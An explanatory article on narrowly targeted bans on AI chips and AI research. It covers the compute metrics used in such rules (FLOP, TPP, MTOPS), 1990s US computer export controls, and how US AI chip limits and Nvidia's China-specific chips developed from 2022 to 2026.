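# Narrowly targeted bans on AI chips and AI research: design and scope

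## What a narrow ban is and how AI computing is measured

A narrow ban on artificial intelligence (AI) forbids specified hardware, uses of hardware or research activities, and leaves other computing lawful. The main example in force is the US government's requirement, introduced in October 2022, that exporters get a licence before they ship the fastest AI chips to China. Most ordinary processors fall outside those limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would go much further and limit the training of AI models, and some AI research, worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

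A general halt is easier to draft than a narrow ban because drafters don't have to separate dangerous AI work from the rest. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, preventing superintelligent AI for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Scher and colleagues have the same aim but would ban less. Under their treaty, people could keep running today's AI models, train small new ones without asking permission, and seek exemptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. A halt to all computing would be far broader than either plan, since it would include phones and payroll systems. Even the essay would let factories keep making phone chips, with monitors checking that the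 same production lines don't make specialised AI chips.

### Who wants a ban and who objects

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The preface describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists fears that people will lose their economic role and civil liberties, along with national security risks and human extinction.

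By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signers include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The sentence they signed states a goal but includes no threshold, list of chips or provision for inspectors.

Scher and colleagues argue that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) before somebody builds superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other hazard. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Still, they write that bans are not usually the best way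 to handle a dangerous technology and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", which is a large part of why they want their ban to be narrow.

Others oppose any ban, narrow or broad. Scher and colleagues compare their plan with several alternatives. One, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner laid out in 2024, is to race ahead and slow one's opponents. On this view, a ban would give up a lead. Another is to strengthen defenders early, for which they cite Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among others. Some also expect AI systems to do the alignment research themselves, so that a short pause might be enough.

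Scher and colleagues reply to the defenders that some weapons, such as biological ones, may stay cheaper to use than to defend against. They reply to those who would automate alignment research that an early AI system doing that work would itself have to be aligned, or at least controllable. They concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, cost industry and financial markets money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and give governments tools that an authoritarian could abuse. They think superintelligence controlled by perhaps ten people would be worse. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, because someone who puts the odds at one in ten thousand has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

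Narrow controls also draw complaints. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised US chip limits, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security answered public comments on the original 2022 rule. A member of Congress passed on one constituent's view that the rule was too broad, would hurt American industry and would leave a gap for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. Another commenter worried that firms unable to follow the rule's technicalities would "over-comply" and drop legal trade.

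### Training, inference and FLOP

Today's AI models are very long lists of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, with the parameters fixed.

Training a model and running it need very different amounts of hardware. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it. This is why drafters mostly aim at training. A government can find a building with 100,000 chips. If it waits until a dangerous model exists, it has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy, and copying a model is about as easy as copying any other large file.

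The distinction between training and inference has become less clear, however. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer at inference, so a limit on training alone does not restrict everything that makes them capable. Barnett partly answers this by suggesting that dangerous amounts of this extra computing may need large clusters, which a government would already be watching.

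The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second, and differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Dividing the training total by this speed gives about 4 billion seconds, or 128 years, for one H100. Ten thousand H100s would need just under five days at full speed. Real clusters run slower than that. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, the training would take a bit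 over nine days.

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that a computer uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 give 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet, the last two figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speeds without it are half as high. These figures therefore need to be halved before they are compared with a legal limit, which reduces the 16-bit figure to about 989 trillion.

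A chip therefore has several speeds, and a law needs one number. The American answer is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of the step "multiply two numbers and add a third". The 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations. Officials use the speed without sparsity, add up all the processing units on the chip, and take whichever precision gives the highest score. For one H100 at 16 bits:

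2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the same chip does about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the same score apart from rounding. Speed is multiplied by bit length because halving the bits doubles the speed, so the two changes cancel and a maker gains nothing by quoting one precision over the other. At 64 bits, which matters more for scientific simulation, the score is only 67 × 64, or 4,288. The H100's high TPP therefore comes from the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

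### What sets AI chips apart

Most of the work in training or running a model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers together and adding up the results. Nvidia's H100 chip has dedicated circuits for this, called Tensor Cores. They can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from it. It also has very fast links to neighbouring chips, draws up to 700 watts, and cost around $30,000 in mid-2025. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, chips like this are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than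 consumer central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

Some chips, such as the H100, are clearly AI chips, but Scher and colleagues say there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. One reason is that CPUs are gradually turning into AI chips. Designers have started to build matrix-multiplication units into CPUs because sending data to a separate AI chip takes time, and programming the pair is harder than programming one processor.

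For *A Growing Yard*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked more than 900 products against the American limits. They found that three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip would probably need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs would probably need an expedited one. CSET doubts that officials meant to catch any of them, since the government's list of chip types leaves CPUs out. HBM is rare in CPUs, but it would still be an imperfect marker of AI chips because Intel already sells some Xeons that have it. AI chips also run physics and weather simulations.

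Definitions matter less when rules apply to chip factories, because there are so few of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on high-end chips. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the shares total 101% because of rounding).

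According to a guess on the book's website, even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate this chain. Barnett concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding the ones already sold. Production is not completely concentrated, though, because China makes its own AI chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicted that these would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards.

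### Where a ban can draw its line

The simplest rule covers chips at or above a certain TPP, and an official can apply it with little more than a data sheet. But several chips just under the threshold can do the work of one above it. A drafter can address this by limiting the quantity that anyone holds together, as Scher and colleagues do when they add up the capacity of all the chips in a linked cluster. Enforcing that limit requires finding the clusters.

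Limits on hardware affect weather forecasters as well as AI developers. A restriction based on use can avoid this by forbidding, for example, large training runs while permitting everything else on the same machines. However, someone has to check what the chips are doing, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require inspectors with ongoing physical access, at least at first. A restriction based on the user limits who can hold the chips. American licensing works partly this way, because it considers the destination country and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. This approach makes sense if the worry is a particular rival's army, but it does much less about a danger that could come from any developer, including those at home.

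It is harder to define which research a ban covers than which hardware. A ban can define research by its expected results, but then someone has to judge those results before they exist. Barnett suggests restricting work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or let people train large models across scattered small clusters.

The remaining option is to go by the capability of the finished system, which is what worries the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no one can safely test for that. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this before training it, so they count FLOP instead. They admit that even their definition of plain "AI" may be broad enough to cover a spellchecker. In general,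 the easier a line is to check, the less closely it tracks the danger.

A gaming card shows how a threshold can cover too many chips or too few. Under the 2023 American rule, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres fell under the AI-chip limits only if its TPP was 4,800 or more. The GeForce RTX 4090, a card for playing video games, was apparently over that threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the 4090D.

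Gaming cards below the threshold stayed exempt, and IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with better memory for AI work. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, although IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster in 2025. Raising the threshold would restrict fewer gamers but let more AI computing through. IAPS advised the government to keep the "designed or marketed" test for now because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't design around.

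## Computer export limits in the 1990s

An Apple desktop crossed an American export limit in 1999, years before the RTX 4090 did. In the 1990s US officials required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, because they worried that countries such as China, Russia and India would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft. They called any machine above the limit a "high-performance computer", so the term's meaning changed whenever they moved the limit.

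They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the method. An exporter took the number of operations each processor could do per second and multiplied it by a factor for precision, which the rule called word length:

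factor = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

Under the 1990s limits, a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Today's TPP measure gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, with a 16-bit operation counting a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

For a machine with several processors, the exporter added up the processors' scores after reducing some of them. If the processors did not share memory, the fastest counted in full, the next 31 for at most 75% each, and any beyond the 256th for at most 30%. Computers joined by an ordinary local network, such as a room of linked PCs, were rated separately.

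The 1994 rule raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, says the United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, objected.

### Four groups of countries

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (January 1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and South Africa, had a limit of 10,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Tier 3, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

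The limits then rose quickly. Each figure below is the speed, in MTOPS, above which a sale needed an individual licence.

| Date of change | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 |

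Most of these figures come from the bureau's rules, including *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), its October 2000 rule and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). McLoughlin and Fergusson supply the 2002 limit and the Tier 3 figure for March 2000. The Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. Military buyers had a lower limit until 2000, when officials dropped the distinction.

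The bureau gave two reasons for its 1996 figures. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it had found a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 MTOPS and above. By July 1999 the second reason had weakened. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) reported that the national security agencies had found no definitive line separating militarily useful speeds from others. Officials instead considered which computers they could still control, and decided that those of up to 6,500 MTOPS were already too widely sold.

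Civilian and military buyers were also hard to tell apart. From 1996, exporters had to judge for themselves which kind they were selling to. By 1997, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 16 IBM computers, and a Chinese military research institute had bought a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong, both without licences. The Sun machine came back to the United States. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM computers to a commercial computing centre.

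Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify the government before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence application. The law also made the president wait six months before raising the notification level. After each export, officials had to check that the computer was where it was supposed to be. By November 1998 they had checked 104 of the 390 machines exported in the 1998 fiscal year. Almost two-thirds of the rest were in China, which had not allowed these checks before June 1998.

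### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 in September 1999. *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (1999) gives the performance of the 450 MHz model as 2,775 MTOPS and that of an upcoming 500 MHz model as 3,084 MTOPS. Hoydysh spoke for a coalition of computer companies that included Apple.

Apple used the export limits in its marketing. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, a television advertisement announced that the Power Mac G4 had been "classified as a weapon by the US government" and called Pentium PCs harmless. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still describes the machine as banned from export to the listed countries.

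The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect that August, allowed civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries to buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. But until January 23, 2000, exporters still had to notify the government about every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed a licence above that speed.

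That was manageable for a company selling one large server to a known customer, but personal computers went through chains of distributors. At the House Committee on Armed Services hearing *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), Hoydysh said that exporters had to identify the final buyer at the time of export, which many of his members could not do. Some gave up sales, and others reduced their products' capability to get under the limit. According to an Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January. The notification rule seems to have worked much like a ban.

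The White House had announced a fix on July 1, 1999, before the G4 went on sale. It would raise both the notification level and the limit for military buyers to 6,500 MTOPS. The six-month wait delayed both changes until January 2000. Hoydysh said the industry's product introduction cycle was typically three months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told the same hearing that the old level should stay. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had counted 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials let 828 go ahead without a licence and required applications for 101. They approved 16 of those, denied six and returned 79 without action, which blocked the sales. Milhollin pointed to the blocked sale of a $250,000 computer to the company that ran India's plutonium-producing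 reactors. He said the burden on industry was three or four notices a day. He predicted that with a 6,500 limit at least 100 American computers would reach military or weapons sites.

His examples do suggest that the notices stopped some sales worth stopping. But GAO's count ended six months before the first single-processor PC crossed 2,000 MTOPS, so it's poor evidence of how well the system would have worked for mass-market machines.

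### Linking ordinary computers

By 2000 the formula's bigger weakness was how it treated networks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. The Tier 3 limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. By simple addition, 23 of the faster G4s would reach 70,000. The report included photographs of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

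A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Stephen Bryen, a former Defense Department export official, told the House committee that supercomputers also link processors to memory much more tightly than desktops do. He saw no point in controlling desktops and wanted a formula for distinguishing them from supercomputers.

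In 1995 the Stanford researchers Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart finished *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments that became a key element in the 1996 decision. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the study found that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls because computing had advanced and spread around the world. For the short term, it recommended basing thresholds on important military applications and accepting that some technology could not be controlled.

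Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set three conditions for effective export controls. Some important security problems must be impossible to solve well without high-performance computers, some countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The researchers could not establish which countries met the second condition; they had asked the US national security community but "received few answers".

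GAO found that the study listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the president's report justifying that limit covered only 22. Those 172 uses didn't necessarily require such fast machines. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, about a third of a G4's rating.

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", a measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 40-member export-control group, had agreed on the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave ordinary processors credit for operations on short numbers, which they used for multimedia, and so overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

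The new formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

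This addressed part of Bryen's complaint, since the formula now treated special-purpose machines more strictly than collections of ordinary chips. Officials thought they could still control custom-built, high-end systems, but they gave up on controlling smaller clusters. When they set the limit, they took account of Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new limit still did not fully meet Congress's requirements.

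The 2006 limit is also outdated. One H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even with the lower multiplier it would score about 20 weighted teraflops, or 27 times that limit.

### Raising the limit, and the comparison with AI chips

A fixed performance limit will eventually cover desktops, but a limit raised to match the market, as this one was, goes up regardless of what the computers can do for a weapons programme. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because manufacturers expected a common eight-processor computer to reach 26,000 early the next year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the case for raising the limit to 190,000 because it also focused on which computers were available.

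The defence of looser limits is that restricting computers buyers can get elsewhere reduces exports without stopping anyone from getting them. This holds only if other countries sell comparable machines. Hoydysh listed competitors in Japan, Germany, Taiwan and France, and expected foreign firms to sell over a million of the five million multiprocessor machines sold in 2000. Yet in a 1998 report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO had found that Tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. Milhollin said in October 1999 that 7,000-MTOPS computers, which industry had expected to be common by 1997, still weren't widely available. Officials probably relaxed the limits too early in 1996. They had much less choice about the old 2,000-MTOPS limit by August 2000, when a single mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

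The clustering problem also applies to AI chips, because developers link them together. In 2006 officials stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because it was a poor measure of performance in scientific computing, but an H100 is useful for AI because of that arithmetic. An old formula can therefore miss the machines a rule is meant to cover, even if officials keep updating the limit.

The comparison with AI chips is weakest on supply. In the 1990s, manufacturers in many countries built computers around chips that sold by the million, whereas advanced AI chips have few suppliers. Two dozen desktops, which together could exceed the 2000 export limit, are also far easier to hide than the clusters that train leading AI models.

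The purpose of the limit also affects how safely a government can raise it. The computing needed to design a particular warhead stays much the same from year to year, so once desktops can do the job, limiting computers achieves little. If the aim is to keep a rival's AI behind one's own, the gap matters more than the absolute level of computing, so the limit could rise with the leading chips and still serve its purpose. A limit meant to prevent dangerous AI anywhere is harder to raise safely. Faster gaming cards create pressure to raise it, but algorithmic progress (better methods that need less computation for the same capability) is a reason to lower it.

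## US performance limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The 1990s limits were based on a single measure of a computer's speed. The first US limits for AI chips, issued in October 2022, used two measures, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a new entry for these chips, 3A090, to its list of controlled goods. Officials have rewritten that entry several times since, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed products for China that fell just short of its thresholds.

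### Speed and links, October 2022

Officials set the first threshold, for speed, at 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP). In the bureau's example, a chip reaches that threshold with 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips, in both directions combined and excluding its memory. Developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave the processors idle.

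Nvidia's A100, its top data-centre chip before the H100, was slightly over the rule's processing threshold and exactly at its threshold for link speed. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's score of 15,824 but links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a chipmaker could not comply by slowing the links with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

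Slower links handicapped AI training only slightly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

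Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The bureau therefore claims authority over certain foreign-made chips if the factory used American technology, software or tools, and it says nobody can make advanced chips without these. In 2022 officials reviewed most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they expected to refuse them.

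### Performance density, October 2023

A year later the bureau dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a data-centre chip. The A800 and H800 already scored above 4,800, so this change would have been enough to restrict them, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials attributed their restriction to a new "performance density threshold".

Performance density addresses another loophole, in which buyers link several chips that each fall below the limit. Density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the processing silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A small chip with a modest TPP can still have a high density. The strictest density threshold is 5.92, about what a chip the size of the H100 would score with a TPP of 4,800.

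The 2023 limits sort chips for export to China as follows. A chip exactly at the upper figure of a range belongs in the stricter row.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Data-centre | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Data-centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
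| Data-centre | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |

A chip that fits none of these rows needs neither a licence nor a notice under the performance limits, although separate bans on military buyers and blacklisted companies still apply.

The bureau's 2022 limits applied mainly to China. In November 2023 it began requiring licences for exports to several dozen countries, including all those under a US arms embargo, because officials feared that buyers elsewhere would pass chips on to China. Officials expected to approve most sales to the countries without an embargo. The bureau also began requiring a licence for sales to companies with headquarters or a parent in an embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, so that a Chinese firm couldn't avoid the limits by putting its data centre abroad.

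### The H20, worked through

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the sparsity shortcut. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres.

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20's TPP is well under 4,800, so the first row of the table doesn't apply. The second row starts at a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 exceeds, but it applies only to chips with a density of at least 5.92, and the H20's density is 2.91. The third row starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 falls short by 32 points, or 1.3%. The fourth row requires a density of at least 3.2, which is also above the H20's. Nvidia could therefore ship the chip to ordinary Chinese customers without notifying the US government.

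Nvidia kept the density low by using a large die and switching off much of its processing. At the same speed, a die of 740 square millimetres would have reached a density of 3.2 and required a notice, while one of 400 square millimetres would have reached 5.92 and required a licence. The density rule succeeded in ruling out a small, cheap chip, but it also meant that China got a slow processor on a very large die, which wastes scarce factory capacity.

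But the bureau's limits no longer covered the speed of links between chips, and they had never covered memory. The H20 gave Chinese buyers 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but the same 900 gigabytes per second between chips. It also had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 96 gigabytes against 80, and could read it 19% faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350.

This trade-off makes the H20 poor for training but quite good for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user, an H20 could read all of them at most 57 times a second (4,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB), and an H100 at most 48 times. Operators serving many users at once can use each read for all of them, which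 makes arithmetic speed matter more. Still, the 2023 limits were designed to restrict training, and reasoning models soon made inference more important.

### Gaming cards and "designed or marketed"

The last row of the table covers chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres. By Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 4090 gaming card does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia could have kept selling it in China under an exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security created for consumer-grade chips. The exporter must have a written purchase order, notify the bureau before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether to object. The exception doesn't cover sales to military buyers.

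Nvidia instead made the 4090D, whose TPP is about 4,700 and which needs no notice. It did much the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090 D, which it advertised at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750, 1% under the limit.

Whether a chip needs an export licence can depend on how its maker markets it. The 4090D's silicon measures about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 7.7. Nvidia can sell it as a gaming card without a licence, but selling the same chip for data centres would require one, which officials would normally refuse.

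The rule depends on how a card was designed and marketed, so an exporter who wants the easier treatment must be able to show that neither the design nor the marketing was aimed at data centres. The bureau gave no technical test for this. An exporter would presumably point to the data sheet, advertising, video outputs and cooling, and a single brochure offering the card for servers could be enough to lose the argument. Nvidia's case is helped by its GeForce software licence, which forbids most data-centre use. None of this evidence concerns what the buyer plans to do, which makes the rule easy for an honest exporter to apply. But cards that workshops refit for AI after the sale still count as gaming cards under the limits, so the rule does little to stop a determined customer.

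### Memory in 2024 and the H20 letter in 2025

A Chinese company could also design its own processor and buy the memory abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090. The bureau argued that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and speed, and it was worried about China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. Exporters had until December 31, 2024, to comply.

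The limit is on "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area. A stack needs a licence if it exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is 220 gigabytes per second for a stack of 110 square millimetres. Each of the H100's five stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes per second, roughly three times that amount. The limit covers essentially all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that an AI chip designer would want.

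However, the limit does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing. Officials judge such a product by its TPP and density instead. A Chinese buyer could therefore still get 96 gigabytes of HBM with every H20, though it could no longer import HBM separately.

The government closed this gap in April 2025 without rewriting 3A090. On April 15 Nvidia told investors that officials were requiring a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited concerns about Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308.

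Officials can issue a letter quickly and name the specific product that concerns them. But other companies can't look up its terms as they can with a published limit, and officials can reverse it just as quickly. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the H20 licences after all.

### Case-by-case review, January 2026

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The bureau published its rule on January 15, 2026, in the Federal Register (2026). The same chips still needed a licence, but the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for those with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed of all the chip's working memory including HBM, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials now had a published threshold for the memory speed of a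 complete AI chip, although they used it to decide which chips they might approve.

Both ceilings seem to have been set to fit products already on sale. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,830 and reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and reads memory at 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and is still subject to the presumption of denial. China could now apply for the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, a chip whose performance had been high enough to require a licence nine months earlier.

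The conditions restrict exports more than the performance limits do. An exporter has to supply nine certifications. The most unusual one caps the total processing performance of a product sent to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received of the same product since it went on sale. For every two H200s delivered in the United States, at most one can go to China or Macau.

This makes another chip like the H20 very difficult to export, because a chip designed only for China would have no American sales and exports are capped at half of those sales. The bureau also limited the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. After three years in which Nvidia built products to fit the limits, officials had found a condition that doesn't require them to guess which specification the next product will keep high.

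The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer can't be a military or intelligence user, and must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must give the bureau a list of the buyer's remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. The buyer needs the bureau's permission to pass on models trained on the chips to customers who weren't named in the application.

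An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also suits the US government, which wants a share of the money. Trump had said that 25% would be "paid to the United States of America", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

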